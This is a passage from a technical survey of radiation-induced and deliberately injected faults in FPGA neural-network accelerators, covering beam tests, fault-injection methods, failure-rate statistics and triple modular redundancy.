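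One strike can also corrupt many weights. In a beam test, Agiakatsikas and colleagues saw a single event overwrite almost all of a 1,024-word memory block. Every even-numbered word received the value of word 1,022, and every odd-numbered word received that of word 1,023. If the block had held 4,096 8-bit weights, only eight independent values would have remained. An error-correcting code might miss this, because the event could copy the check bits along with the data.

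A flip-flop that holds a wrong value usually takes a new one at the next clock cycle, according to Microchip's *A Comparison of Configuration Upsets and Data Upsets*. By then, the accelerator may already have added the wrong value to a sum that it writes to memory and uses in later layers. This can spoil the result for the current image but not for the next one. A wrong value in a control circuit's flip-flop is more dangerous, because it can leave the accelerator waiting for an event that never comes.

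In external DRAM, a flipped bit in the camera image disappears with the next frame, but software loads the weights only at start-up, so an error in them could last for the whole journey. An error in the DPU's instructions could last as long, and if it changes an address, it might also make the accelerator overwrite other data.

The connection to DRAM can fail even if the stored data are correct. In Wilson and colleagues' triplicated computer, 91 of the 119 failures they could trace to a part of the design involved the DRAM interface, and 71 of those came from the interface's wiring inside the FPGA. Zynq chips have a hardwired memory controller, which avoids much of this risk, but the DPU's path to that controller still runs through the fabric.

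### Faults in the AXI interconnect

A fault in the interconnect can affect every accelerator that shares it. De Sio, Azimi and Sterpone (2020), in *On the Analysis of Radiation-induced Failures in the AXI Interconnect Module*, tested a Zynq-7000 chip whose processor sent the same inputs to two identical circuits through one interconnect. In each of 10,000 trials, they flipped one of the configuration bits that define the interconnect and the unused resources around it.

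Only 3.06% of the bit flips caused errors. About half of these errors made both circuits unreachable, which software can detect with a time limit. In another 12% of the errors, the two circuits returned different results, so a comparison would have revealed the fault. But in 33%, both returned the same wrong result.

Most of the data errors were stuck bits, which stayed at 0 or 1 regardless of what the sender transmitted. They always affected the same bit positions for both circuits, so duplicating an accelerator behind a shared interconnect would not detect them.

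On a 32-bit connection that carries four 8-bit weights at a time, one stuck bit can affect a quarter of all weights. If the sign bit is stuck at 0, a weight of −3 becomes 125. The network would use these wrong weights for every image until the configuration was repaired.

### Processor and operating system failures

In the application processors on Zynq UltraScale+, the data caches and shared cache correct single flipped bits, and the instruction caches detect them and reload the affected line. Agiakatsikas and colleagues note that two flips in the same protected word can still destroy data if the cache holds the only current copy.

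A processor error can crash the inference software while the DPU still works. In a beam test of a program that tracks a camera's position under Linux, one reset was enough to recover from 94 of 133 crashes, but the other 39 needed several resets or a power cycle. So a designer can't assume that one restart will restore the detector. A power cycle would also stop the backup controller that Biondi and colleagues run on the same chip, so the vehicle would need another controller on a separate chip.

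### Why "transient" and "permanent" are poor labels

*Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a configuration upset causes no physical damage, but the altered circuit remains until something reloads the configuration. Engineers usually call a fault transient if it disappears by itself and permanent if the hardware is damaged, so a configuration upset is neither. Microchip's *Effects of Neutrons on Programmable Logic* calls these upsets "firm errors" and warns that thousands or millions of clock cycles may pass before anyone detects the failure.

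The type of fault affects which checks can detect it. Running an inference twice and comparing the results can reveal a brief error in a flip-flop, but it can easily miss an altered adder, which may make the same mistake both times. A fault in the logic can also look intermittent, because a wrong lookup-table entry has no effect until the inputs that select it occur.

Repairing a corrupted configuration doesn't undo the errors it has already caused. Cora and colleagues note that these errors may have spread through the user's circuit before the correction. A control circuit that has entered a wrong state may remain stuck after its logic is repaired, so scrubbing alone may not restart the accelerator.

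### Flash-based and antifuse FPGAs

Some FPGAs store their configuration in cells that particles rarely or never flip. Microchip's PolarFire family uses flash-type cells, which hold charge in an insulating nitride layer, according to the company's *Single Event Effects Immunity of FPGA Configuration Cell*. Antifuse FPGAs are also highly resistant, but users can program them only once, according to EEJournal. An engineer therefore could not later correct a circuit or install a different dataflow network.

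Neither flash-based nor SRAM-based FPGAs protect the data automatically. Microchip, which sells flash-based FPGAs, reports similar upset rates for data memory in both types. Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, provide independent evidence that bits in the weights still flip when the flash configuration stays intact. They put a PolarFire chip in a neutron beam while it recognised handwritten digits with a spiking network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. They never had to reconfigure the chip, but they found 492 flipped bits in the weight memory after the runs in which the network was not learning.

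Only 3.9% of that memory was relevant to the task, and accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes. With learning switched on, accuracy suddenly collapsed in two of six four-hour runs. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that faults outside the weight memory caused this. A flash-based FPGA therefore removes a major cause of persistent faults, but its accelerator still needs protection for weights and control circuits. Switching to one would also require a different accelerator, because the DPU runs only on AMD's chips.

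### When an upset makes a wire slower

An upset can also change a circuit's timing without changing its logic. *GRACIDIT* (2026) describes how a flipped routing bit can attach an unused piece of wire to a working signal. The extra wire must also be charged, so the signal arrives later.

A register needs its input to be stable shortly before the clock edge. If $T$ is the clock period, $t_{\text{arrival}}$ the signal's arrival time and $t_{\text{setup}}$ the time the register needs, the spare time is

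$$s = T - t_{\text{arrival}} - t_{\text{setup}}$$

An additional delay $\Delta t$ on a path does no immediate harm while $\Delta t \le s$, where $s$ is the path's slack. Beyond that, the register may store a wrong value even though every connection is intact. The DPU on the ZCU102 has a clock period of 3.08 ns, and its arithmetic blocks run twice as fast. Agiakatsikas and colleagues had to change the build settings because the design missed its timing targets with the default ones, so some paths probably have little slack.

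Darvishi (2026), in *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption*, looked for such failures on a ZCU104 board in a neutron beam. A processor exchanged data with several identical accelerators over AXI, and a second board outside the beam checked the results. Darvishi placed eight ring oscillators in and around the interconnect. Each was a loop of two lookup tables and a long wire, so a slower wire lowered its frequency. Darvishi counted a lasting frequency shift of more than 0.5% as a delay event.

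The test recorded 2.48 million correct transfers, 53 failures and eight delay events. Darvishi then counted the failures that occurred within a fixed window after a delay event:

| Type of failure | Total | Within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer stalled | 21 | 3 |
| AXI reported an error | 14 | 2 |
| Silent data corruption | 18 | 4 |
| All | 53 | 9 |

The nine matches are 17% of the 53 failures. They could be coincidence, depending on how much of the test the eight windows covered, but Darvishi gives neither the windows' length nor the number of matches expected by chance. Chance alone would produce about nine matches if the windows together covered 17% of the test, but only two or three if they covered 5%.

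Darvishi divides the four silent corruptions by the eight delay events and reports a 50% probability that a silent corruption follows a delay event. This calculation is valid only if each corruption followed a different delay event. The paper also contains inconsistencies that matter with so few events. For reported AXI errors, the text gives a probability of 0.250, which is two divided by eight, but the table gives 0.375. One passage describes the fifth oscillator as stable, but a later comparison lists a neutron-induced delay event for it.

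A significant correlation still wouldn't establish the cause. The oscillators have their own wires, so a slower oscillator doesn't prove that any AXI signal was late. One particle might have flipped several bits, one of which slowed the oscillator while another broke the interconnect.

Darvishi also deliberately flipped configuration bits in the eight regions around the oscillators. Six regions showed delay shifts, and four of those also had AXI failures. The two regions without shifts had no failures. If the four regions with failures were chosen at random from the eight, all four would be among the six with shifts about one time in five. The results are grouped by region, so the shift and the failure in a region may have been caused by different flipped bits.

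According to the abstract, the results demonstrate how routing disturbances lead to silent corruption, but the link is described in the discussion only as a statistical association. The weaker claim is justified because the experiment doesn't show that this mechanism, though plausible, caused any of the 18 silent corruptions. A better test would flip the same bit at two clock speeds. If the error disappeared at the slower speed, additional delay would be the likely cause, because a broken connection should produce the error at both speeds.

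*Vulnerability-Weighted Routing of Timing-Critical Nets for Configuration-Upset-Resilient SRAM-Based FPGAs* (2026) proposes a way for the design tool to reduce the risk when it chooses the wires. The tool considers both a signal's normal delay and how much an upset could delay the signal.

### Ageing, temperature and supply voltage

Transistors also slow down as they age, especially in harsh conditions such as heat. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (2024) reports that 298 FPGAs in use at an X-ray laser facility were slower than unused ones, with longer delays at higher radiation doses. The change is small, however. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (2024) found a median frequency shift of 0.064% over 280 days. At that rate, ten years would add about 26 ps to a path that fills the DPU's 3.08 ns clock period. Some parts of the chips had degraded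 much more than others, so the median may understate the risk to a critical path.

Ageing isn't strictly permanent either. In experiments on a new ZCU102, *Pentimento* (2023) found that part of the added delay disappeared when conditions changed.

Design tools include a timing margin for variations in temperature and voltage. Lowering the supply voltage saves power but uses up this margin. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020) explains that below a certain voltage, circuits become too slow and memory bits flip, which can reduce a network's accuracy or crash the system. According to *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020), one board had up to 23,706 memory faults between 0.60 and 0.54 V, while another had at most 2,274 over a similar range.

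Faults caused by low voltage typically stay in the same cells if the voltage is fixed. Each chip has its own pattern of faults, so a test on one chip can't show which weights will fail on another. Low voltage can also affect many cells at once, unlike a particle strike.

### Deliberate faults

An attacker may try to cause similar errors by disturbing the power supply, the clock or the memory. *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues, simulated these errors by altering weights in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Changing 7% of the weights, chosen from those with the largest magnitudes, could reduce the network's accuracy to below 50%. Random upsets would rarely affect such a damaging set of weights.

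Several protections against accidental faults also help against deliberate attacks. A watchdog can detect that an accelerator has stopped, whatever the cause, and comparing results from duplicated weights can reveal both deliberate and random changes. More spare time per clock cycle makes natural and deliberate voltage drops less likely to cause errors. Error-correcting codes help as long as the number of flipped bits stays within their limits, which an attacker may try to exceed.

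Triplication is less dependable against attacks because it assumes that at most one copy is wrong at a time. Disturbing a shared clock or power supply can affect all three copies and the voter. If the system checks only some of the weights, an attacker who knows which ones could target the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest randomly choosing which weights to check each time the system loads the network.

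## Measuring fault tolerance with particle beams and fault injection

An accelerator's failure rate depends on how often upsets occur and what fraction of them do harm. Natural upsets are too rare to measure either quantity on one device. Agiakatsikas and colleagues estimate that, in New York at sea level, the memories in the FPGA fabric of a ZCU102's chip have one upset about every 75 years. Engineers therefore create upsets, either with a particle beam or through fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits.

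### Four ways to cause a fault

| Method | What it can corrupt | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beam test | Everything in the beam | Where a fault began and how it spread |
| Configuration-bit injection | Logic and wiring on the real chip | Stored data, processors, DRAM, and how often upsets occur |
| Circuit simulation | Any register or signal in any clock cycle | Configuration memory and long workloads |
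| Bit flips in the model | Weights and activations | Control circuits, wiring and crashes |

In a beam test, the device runs its workload in front of a particle source. At ChipIr, a British neutron facility, Agiakatsikas and colleagues exposed ZCU102 boards to 5.6 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The flux in New York is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, so each second in the beam delivered as many neutrons as 49 years of operation there. A beam can also cause effects that nobody thought to inject, such as an event that overwrote almost a whole memory block. But beam time is expensive, and experimenters cannot aim at one bit or repeat an upset. They also see few of the signals inside the chip, which is why *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) uses simulation instead.

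Configuration-bit injection needs only an FPGA board. Software flips one bit in the configuration data, loads the altered circuit and runs the network. The engineer knows which bit changed and can flip it again. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) used this method on the closed-source DPU in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*. Each fault took about 10.5 seconds, including 9.4 seconds to load the configuration. Darvishi built the injector into the design, where it accesses configuration memory through an internal port.

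A circuit simulation needs a description of the accelerator's registers and signals, which AMD does not publish for the DPU. Simulation is also slow. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated 100,000 faults per scenario in an accelerator for satellites and had to use smaller network layers to keep the run time manageable.

The method that needs the fewest resources flips bits in the weights or activations while the network runs in ordinary machine-learning software. Buccellato and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds per fault on a desktop computer. Because this test doesn't run on an accelerator, it can't reproduce accelerator crashes.

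### Outcome classes

*Safe-NEureka* distinguishes four outcomes: no effect, an error that the accelerator detects and corrects, a wrong result, and a hang. Tests of image classifiers often further divide wrong results into tolerable errors, which change the scores for each class but not which class scores highest, and critical errors, which change the highest-scoring class.

A test detects only errors in the outputs that its checker compares. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 0.70 for "pedestrian" and 0.20 for "cyclist", and an upset changes these to 0.45 and 0.40. A checker that compares only the top class finds no error, while one that compares scores does. The difference could matter in a car, where an object detector that discards boxes with scores below 0.5 would drop the pedestrian with the same change in score.

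### Neutron tests of the DPU

Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on the largest DPU in a neutron beam for about three hours. Each run classified an image, and their software compared the scores with the correct ones:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,964 | 49.5% |
| Tolerable error | 2,886 | 48.2% |
| Critical error | 46 | 0.8% |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% |

Of the 2,932 runs with wrong scores, only 46 changed the class. A top-class checker would have missed the other 98.4%.

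These figures come from the 2023 paper. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2021) evidently describes the same experiment, so it is not a separate baseline. It lists the same numbers of correct, tolerable and critical runs, which total 5,896. Adding the 89 crashes reported in the 2023 paper gives that paper's total of 5,985. However, the 2021 paper states that no application crashed, which contradicts the later count.

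The test conditions were far harsher than those in any car. An average of 0.69 upsets per 1.7-second run hit memory that the DPU used, and nothing repaired the configuration until the next reset. The DPU still chose the right class in 98% of runs.

The number of tolerable errors is probably inflated. According to the 2023 paper, the board was supposed to be reset after every error, but 2,886 restarts of 38 seconds each would have taken 30 hours. In the 2021 paper, Agiakatsikas and colleagues mention resets only after critical errors and timeouts, which fits a three-hour session much better. If the board was not reset after tolerable errors, one lasting upset could have corrupted several runs in a row and been counted as a new error each time.

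### Proton tests of a Tensil accelerator

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of persistent errors. They put a Tensil systolic array on an Ultra96-V2 board, which has a smaller Zynq UltraScale+ chip and DRAM without error correction. Under Linux, the accelerator classified ten small images in random order, in blocks of 100 inferences. The accelerator's only protection was software that reloaded the FPGA configuration and the model after each block.

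The board received $4.29 \cdot 10^{10}$ protons per square centimetre in the monitored periods, at energies from 20 to 58 MeV. The workload stopped seven times. Two of these stops required only a program restart, and four required a reboot or board reset. In the remaining case, the board did not boot until the experimenters switched off the beam and cycled the power.

Two other events corrupted the output without stopping the program. One block contained three wrong classes, but the log did not preserve their order. In another block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. The program kept returning answers every 23 to 24 ms, the kernel log contained no related message, and the power readings were normal. A test of 10 MB of DRAM had passed just before the block. A watchdog that only checks whether results arrive would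 not have detected the 39 wrong answers.

The software was not rereading an old result, because the last correct answer was "dog". Nor were the scores all identical, since that would have produced the first class, "airplane". A damaged constant in DRAM, a stuck adder or a corrupted instruction sequence could each explain the pattern. The error was still present after 0.9 seconds, when the scheduled reload ended the block. The next block failed to start, so nobody knows whether the reload removed the fault.

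Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers as one event, because they probably had one cause. They recorded only the top class, so they could not detect tolerable errors. They also have class records for only 62 of the 92 blocks they started. The neural-network accelerator was idle for most of the beam time, because a block's inferences took 2.34 seconds and blocks typically started 40 seconds apart. An accelerator that runs continuously might therefore produce more wrong answers per proton than this test suggests.

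### What the beam geometry cannot establish

Memon and colleagues used two beam widths. The narrow beam mainly covered the chip, and the wide one also covered the DRAM and other parts of the board. All nine events occurred in the wide beam, which might suggest that the DRAM caused them.

The experiment can't establish this. Every run with the wide beam came after the runs with the narrow one, when the board had absorbed more radiation. Only the wide-beam runs used the highest energy. The narrow beam may also have touched the edge of the DRAM, since its opening was 25 mm wide and the chip's package only 19 mm. Even if beam width did matter, the cause could be any of the additional circuitry that the wide beam covered.

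The statistical evidence is weak too. Only three interruptions occurred at energies where both widths were tested, one at 20 MeV and two at 40 MeV. The wide beam delivered 39.6% of the protons at 20 MeV and 19.9% at 40 MeV. If width made no difference, the probability that all three interruptions would fall in the wide beam is

$$0.396 \cdot 0.199^2 \approx 0.016$$

This apparently significant result is uncertain because the two interruptions at 40 MeV happened within a few minutes of each other, and the log does not show clearly whether they were separate. The probability rises to as much as 0.46 under other readings of the log and after allowing for timing errors. Memon and colleagues recommend that future tests switch between beam widths in random order.

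### 5,000 configuration faults under 14 networks

Buccellato and colleagues avoided the question of location by choosing the faulty bits themselves. They used the largest DPU on the Kria KV260, another Zynq UltraScale+ board. Their software found the part of configuration memory that holds the DPU, and they drew 5,000 bits from it at random. For each bit, a board loaded a configuration with that bit flipped and classified 500 photographs.

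They repeated this for 14 networks, from MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million weights to VGG19 with 143.7 million, using the same faults and photographs each time. At 10.5 seconds per fault, the 70,000 injections would take about three days on their three boards. The real time was probably longer, because the 10.5-second average includes only 0.9 seconds for inference, while 500 ResNet-50 inferences would take about 5 seconds at the speed that Chen and colleagues measured on a DPU of this size.

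The classes below compare each faulty DPU with a fault-free one, not with the true labels. The shares are averages over the 14 networks.

| Outcome | Effect on the 500 images | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | No score changes | 86.07% |
| Low degradation | Scores change, but no class does | 0.28% |
| Medium degradation | 1 to 50 images change class | 5.92% |
| Strong degradation | More than 50 images change class | 6.61% |
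| Timeout | The device halts or crashes | 1.12% |

About one flip in seven was harmful, in the sense that it changed at least one class or stopped the device. Hardly any flips changed only the scores, whereas nearly all errors in the neutron test did just that. The number of images per fault probably explains much of this difference. Consider a fault that disturbs every score but changes the class of only one image in a hundred. In a test with one image, it would almost always look tolerable. With 500 images, the chance that at least one class changes is

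$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

The severity of the degradation depended on the type of circuit. Flips in the wiring caused strong degradation in 13.2% of cases and medium degradation in 3.9%, compared with 3.3% and 11.4% for flips in lookup tables. This difference makes sense because a lookup-table fault affects only one input combination, while a broken wire can corrupt every value that passes through it. However, the breakdown is inconsistent with the overall timeout share of 1.12%, which cannot be an average across the circuit types because none of them has a share above 0.7%.

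The mix of outcomes was similar for all 14 networks, so Buccellato and colleagues conclude that the DPU's response to faults hardly depends on the network. That seems plausible for image classifiers, but they tested no object detectors. A score change that is tolerable in a classifier can, in a detector, remove a box from the output.

### The same networks with faults in the model

Buccellato and colleagues then ran two fault-injection campaigns on the same networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning program, injecting 5,000 faults per network in each campaign. In one, they flipped a random bit of a random weight, and in the other, they forced a bit in the output of a random layer to 1. The last three columns of the table leave out masked faults, so each column adds up to 100%.

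| Outcome | Weights, all faults | Activations, all faults | DPU, unmasked | Weights, unmasked | Activations, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.13% | 22.76% | – | – | – |
| Low degradation | 50.14% | 58.02% | 2.0% | 50.2% | 75.1% |
| Medium degradation | 24.51% | 12.68% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 16.4% |
| Strong degradation | 25.22% | 6.54% | 47.5% | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Timeout | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |

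Buccellato and colleagues conclude that tests on the model underestimate the impact of faults. This is true if one counts only unmasked faults, of which 98% were harmful on the DPU, compared with 50% in the weights and 25% in the activations. But if one counts all injected faults, the DPU had the lowest share of harmful faults, at 13.7%, compared with 49.7% in the weights and 19.2% in the activations.

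Neither comparison is enough to determine which faults would cause more failures in operation, because that also depends on how many bits of each kind the device contains and how easily a particle flips them. Many configuration bits in the DPU's region have no effect on the circuit, while every weight bit is part of a number the network uses.

The model-level tests also used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the DPU used 8-bit integers, which rule out the largest and smallest errors. The comparison therefore changed both the number format and the place of the fault, and no one can tell from the results how much each contributed. Injecting faults into the 8-bit versions of the same networks would separate the two effects.

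Flips in weights and activations cannot reveal timeouts or the effects of broken wiring, so they cannot replace tests on the hardware. However, Buccellato and colleagues suggest that such flips may be a good approximation for faults in stored data.

### Faults in a binarised network

Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested a dataflow accelerator from FINN. Its network has one-bit weights and activations and recognises handwritten digits with 93% accuracy. The vendor's tool marked 1.94 million of the accelerator's 10.2 million configuration bits as essential. Souvatzoglou and colleagues flipped 194,031 of these essential bits, one at a time, and ran one classification with each fault.

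Of the flips, 4.98% caused tolerable errors, 1.06% caused crashes and 0.23% caused critical errors. The remaining 93.7% had no effect on the output. Differences in the tests could largely explain why this accelerator seems much more robust than the DPU, since classifying one image detects far fewer harmful faults than classifying 500. The choice of bits, however, made this accelerator look less robust, because Souvatzoglou and colleagues flipped only essential bits. They estimate that the share of flips with any effect would fall from 6.27% to 1.2% if they counted all of the accelerator's configuration bits.

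Crashes were more than four times as common as critical errors, so a watchdog could have caught most of the failures in this test. That was not true of the DPU on the KV260.

### What circuit simulation can find

The binarised accelerator is so small that Souvatzoglou and colleagues could also simulate a flip in every flip-flop in every clock cycle. With 6,462 flip-flops and 235 cycles per classification, this came to about 1.5 million faults. Only 0.12% were critical, and most of those in the first layer came from a single 32-bit register. It holds the address of the layer's weights, so a flip there makes the layer use the wrong weights. Without this register, the critical share in the first layer would drop from 0.45% to 0.04%. A beam test would not have identified the register as the source of the wrong answers.

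Exhaustive simulation is impractical for larger designs. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu et al., 2026) studies an FPGA network that selects interesting particle collisions at the Belle II experiment. Injecting one fault into each of the design's 211,245 signals, in separate runs, would have taken about 488 days even on a parallel computer.

They instead injected many faults into each run, for a total of 1,442,840. The full design received a fault every 1,846 ns on average, a rate orders of magnitude higher than in the real detector. Almost every run failed. The results therefore show which parts are most vulnerable, but not how often the system would fail in operation.

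Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested for stalled circuits, runs that took too long, and output with an invalid structure. They fed the network random data and did not check whether its answers were right. Their test complements the many studies that test only for silent data corruption, but a design could pass it even if its output were wrong for every collision.

They also found that the measured time to failure depended on where they monitored the design. When they watched mainly the output, the full design appeared to run for an average of 110.4 µs before it failed. With monitors between the stages, the average was 44.1 µs, because these monitors could detect a stall inside the pipeline before it became visible at the output. For one stage tested alone, the two estimates differed by 78.7%.

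The monitors can point to the wrong stage. In one campaign, when faults hit only the stage after the network, the first sign of trouble in a third of the runs was a stall at the network's output, because a blocked stage stops accepting data and forces the stages before it to stop.

### How many injections are enough

If a test injects $n$ random faults and a fraction $p$ of them cause a certain outcome, the margin of error is

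$$e = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. The margin is largest at $p = 0.5$. For the 5,000 injections of Buccellato and colleagues, it is therefore at most

$$1.96 \cdot \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The timeout share of 1.12% has a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points. All 14 networks ran with the same 5,000 faults, so using 14 networks does not make the sample 14 times larger.

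An engineer can also choose the margin first and calculate the sample size, a method that goes back to *Statistical Fault Injection*. With $N$ possible faults in total,

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \cdot \dfrac{N-1}{z^2\, p(1-p)}}$$

A margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires injecting about 16,600 faults, and this number hardly changes whether the number of possible faults, $N$, is 17 million or 141 million.

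A margin of error of one percentage point may still be too wide. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.16% with a margin of five points, so the true rate could be anything from 0 to 5.16%. They propose injecting faults in stages and recalculating the margin from the observed rate after each stage, so that the test can stop as soon as the result is precise enough.

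A sample of faults that is large enough for a whole network may be far too small for its individual layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, calculated how many faults to sample in the weights of ResNet-20, where 17.2 million stuck-bit faults are possible. A sample of 16,625 gives a margin of error of one percentage point for the whole network, but only 27 of these faults fall in the first layer. The same margin for every layer requires 307,650 faults. To check their method, they injected every possible fault, which took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2.

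Souvatzoglou and colleagues saw the same problem in their accelerator. A small sample, with a five-point margin of error, gave an overall crash rate of 1.20%, close to the 1.06% from the large sample. But the small sample put the crash rates of two layers at 0% and 3.22%, while the large sample put them at 1.29% and 1.23%.

Special care is needed when an outcome never occurs. If its true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing it in none of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

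$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 5,000 injections without a crash, the crash probability could still be 0.06%. The same reasoning applies to the test images. A fault that Buccellato and colleagues call masked affected none of 500 images, but it could still affect 0.6% of similar ones. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one frame every six seconds.

In a beam test, the number of particles per square centimetre replaces $n$, and the limit applies to the cross section. Memon and colleagues saw no interruptions in the narrow beam during $2.36 \cdot 10^{10}$ protons per square centimetre, so the cross section for interruptions in that beam is below about $1.3 \cdot 10^{-10}$ cm². This result does not prove immunity. In the wide beam, seven interruptions gave an estimate of $3.6 \cdot 10^{-10}$ cm², less than three times this limit.

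### From a cross section to a failure rate

The results of a beam test and an injection test can be combined into a failure rate in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours. For upsets in configuration memory,

$$\text{FIT} = \sigma \cdot \Phi \cdot N \cdot h \cdot 10^9$$

The values below are for the largest DPU on a ZCU102 at sea level. The first three come from Agiakatsikas and colleagues, and the last comes from Buccellato and colleagues.

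| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Cross section per configuration bit | $1.84 \cdot 10^{-16}$ cm² |
| $\Phi$ | Neutron flux in New York | 13 per cm² per hour |
| $N$ | Essential bits | 59,281,993 |
| $h$ | Fraction of flips that do harm | 0.1365 |

The first three values give 142 upsets in essential bits per billion hours. Multiplying by the harmful fraction leaves

$$142 \cdot 0.1365 \approx 19 \text{ FIT}$$

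or one harmful upset in about 5,900 years of operation.

This estimate is rough. Earlier measurements of the cross section range from $1.1 \cdot 10^{-16}$ to $3.4 \cdot 10^{-16}$ cm², and that range alone would put the result anywhere between 12 and 36 FIT. The harmful fraction comes from a different board. Buccellato and colleagues also drew their bits from the whole region of the DPU, which may include non-essential bits, so the harmful fraction could be higher among essential bits alone. If all essential bits were harmful, the rate would be 142 FIT.

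The calculation also leaves out the DPU's block memory, whose bits are more sensitive, with a cross section of $1.21 \cdot 10^{-15}$ cm² each. The 522 blocks in use would suffer about 300 upsets per billion hours, but many would do no harm because the DPU soon overwrites the data.

The neutron test is a direct check that includes these upsets and those in the processors. Its cross sections for critical errors and crashes add up to $2.43 \cdot 10^{-9}$ cm², or 32 FIT at sea level. This is reasonably close to 19 FIT, though the two tests define harm differently. Counting tolerable errors as failures too raises the rate more than 20-fold, to about 707 FIT.

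At 40,000 feet, the neutron flux can be 500 times higher than on the ground. For that altitude, Agiakatsikas and colleagues calculate a mean time to failure of 87 months for critical errors and crashes, or only four months if tolerable errors are included. On the ground, a single car will almost certainly never have such a failure, but a manufacturer has to consider the whole fleet. At a rate of 19 FIT, a million cars that each drive for one hour a day would have one harmful upset about every 52 days.

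## Replicating the accelerator or parts of it

The estimate of 19 FIT applies to an unprotected DPU. One way to lower this rate is to run several copies of a circuit on the same data and compare their results. Libano (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Reliability of Matrix Multiplication and Neural Networks*, traces the idea to a 1956 publication by John von Neumann, when computers used unreliable vacuum tubes.

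### Two copies or three

In duplication with comparison, the system uses the output of copy A and raises an alarm if copy B disagrees:

| Copy A | Copy B | Alarm | Output in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Yes | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | No | Wrong |

The comparator cannot identify which copy is wrong. If both copies fail equally often, about half of the alarms occur when the output in use is correct. After an alarm, the road-watching detector has no reliable output for that frame, so it has to hand over to the backup controller or recompute the frame. Recomputing rarely helps when the cause is a flipped configuration bit.

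Triple modular redundancy adds a third copy and replaces the comparator with a voter. If the copies output the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, the voter computes

$$v = ab \lor ac \lor bc$$

This function fits in one lookup table. It corrects a bit as long as only one copy has it wrong, so voting bit by bit can correct some double faults. If the right output is 0110 and two copies deliver 0111 and 1110, the vote is still 0110.

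A voter can also mask a copy that has stopped. Three DPUs finish at slightly different times because they compete for DRAM, but voting software that waits for all three results would hang if one core crashed. It should instead accept the first two results that match.

### When three copies are less reliable than one

Let $R$ be the probability that one copy still works at the end of a mission. If the copies fail independently and the voter never fails, the system works as long as at least two copies do:

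$$R_3 = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

The gain over a single copy is

$$R_3 - R = R(1-R)(2R-1),$$

which is negative when $R$ is below 0.5.

| One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 |

At a constant failure rate $\lambda$, one copy survives until time $t$ with probability $R = e^{-\lambda t}$ and has a mean time to failure of $1/\lambda$. Three copies without repair have a mean time to failure of

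$$\int_0^\infty \left(3e^{-2\lambda t} - 2e^{-3\lambda t}\right) dt = \frac{3}{2\lambda} - \frac{2}{3\lambda} = \frac{5}{6\lambda},$$

which is only 5/6 that of a single copy. With three copies running, the first failure comes after $1/(3\lambda)$ on average. The next one, which defeats the voter, follows after another $1/(2\lambda)$.

Triplication still makes failure much less likely on short missions. At 19 FIT, one DPU has a probability of $p = 1.9 \cdot 10^{-8}$ of suffering a harmful upset during an hour's drive. With three copies, two have to fail in the same hour, which has a probability of about $3p^2 \approx 10^{-15}$. This assumes that the car reloads the configuration before each journey, so that upsets don't accumulate.

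Three copies would become less reliable than one after $\ln 2 / \lambda$, or about 4,100 years on the road. In the ChipIR neutron beam, which delivers as many neutrons per second as New York receives in 49 years, this would happen after about 84 seconds. A beam test without repair could therefore make triplication look useless even if it works well in a car. For harsher environments, *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) recommends combining triplication with frequent scrubbing.

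### The cost of three copies

Triplication adds at least 200% to the area of whatever it protects. Libano points out that a module that uses 40% of an FPGA's logic cannot be triplicated on that chip at all. The table applies this to the DPU, using his figures for the ZCU104 board:

| Resource | Three B4096 cores | Three B1024 cores | On the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic blocks | 1,686 | 462 | 1,728 |
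| Block memories | 255 | 138 | 312 |
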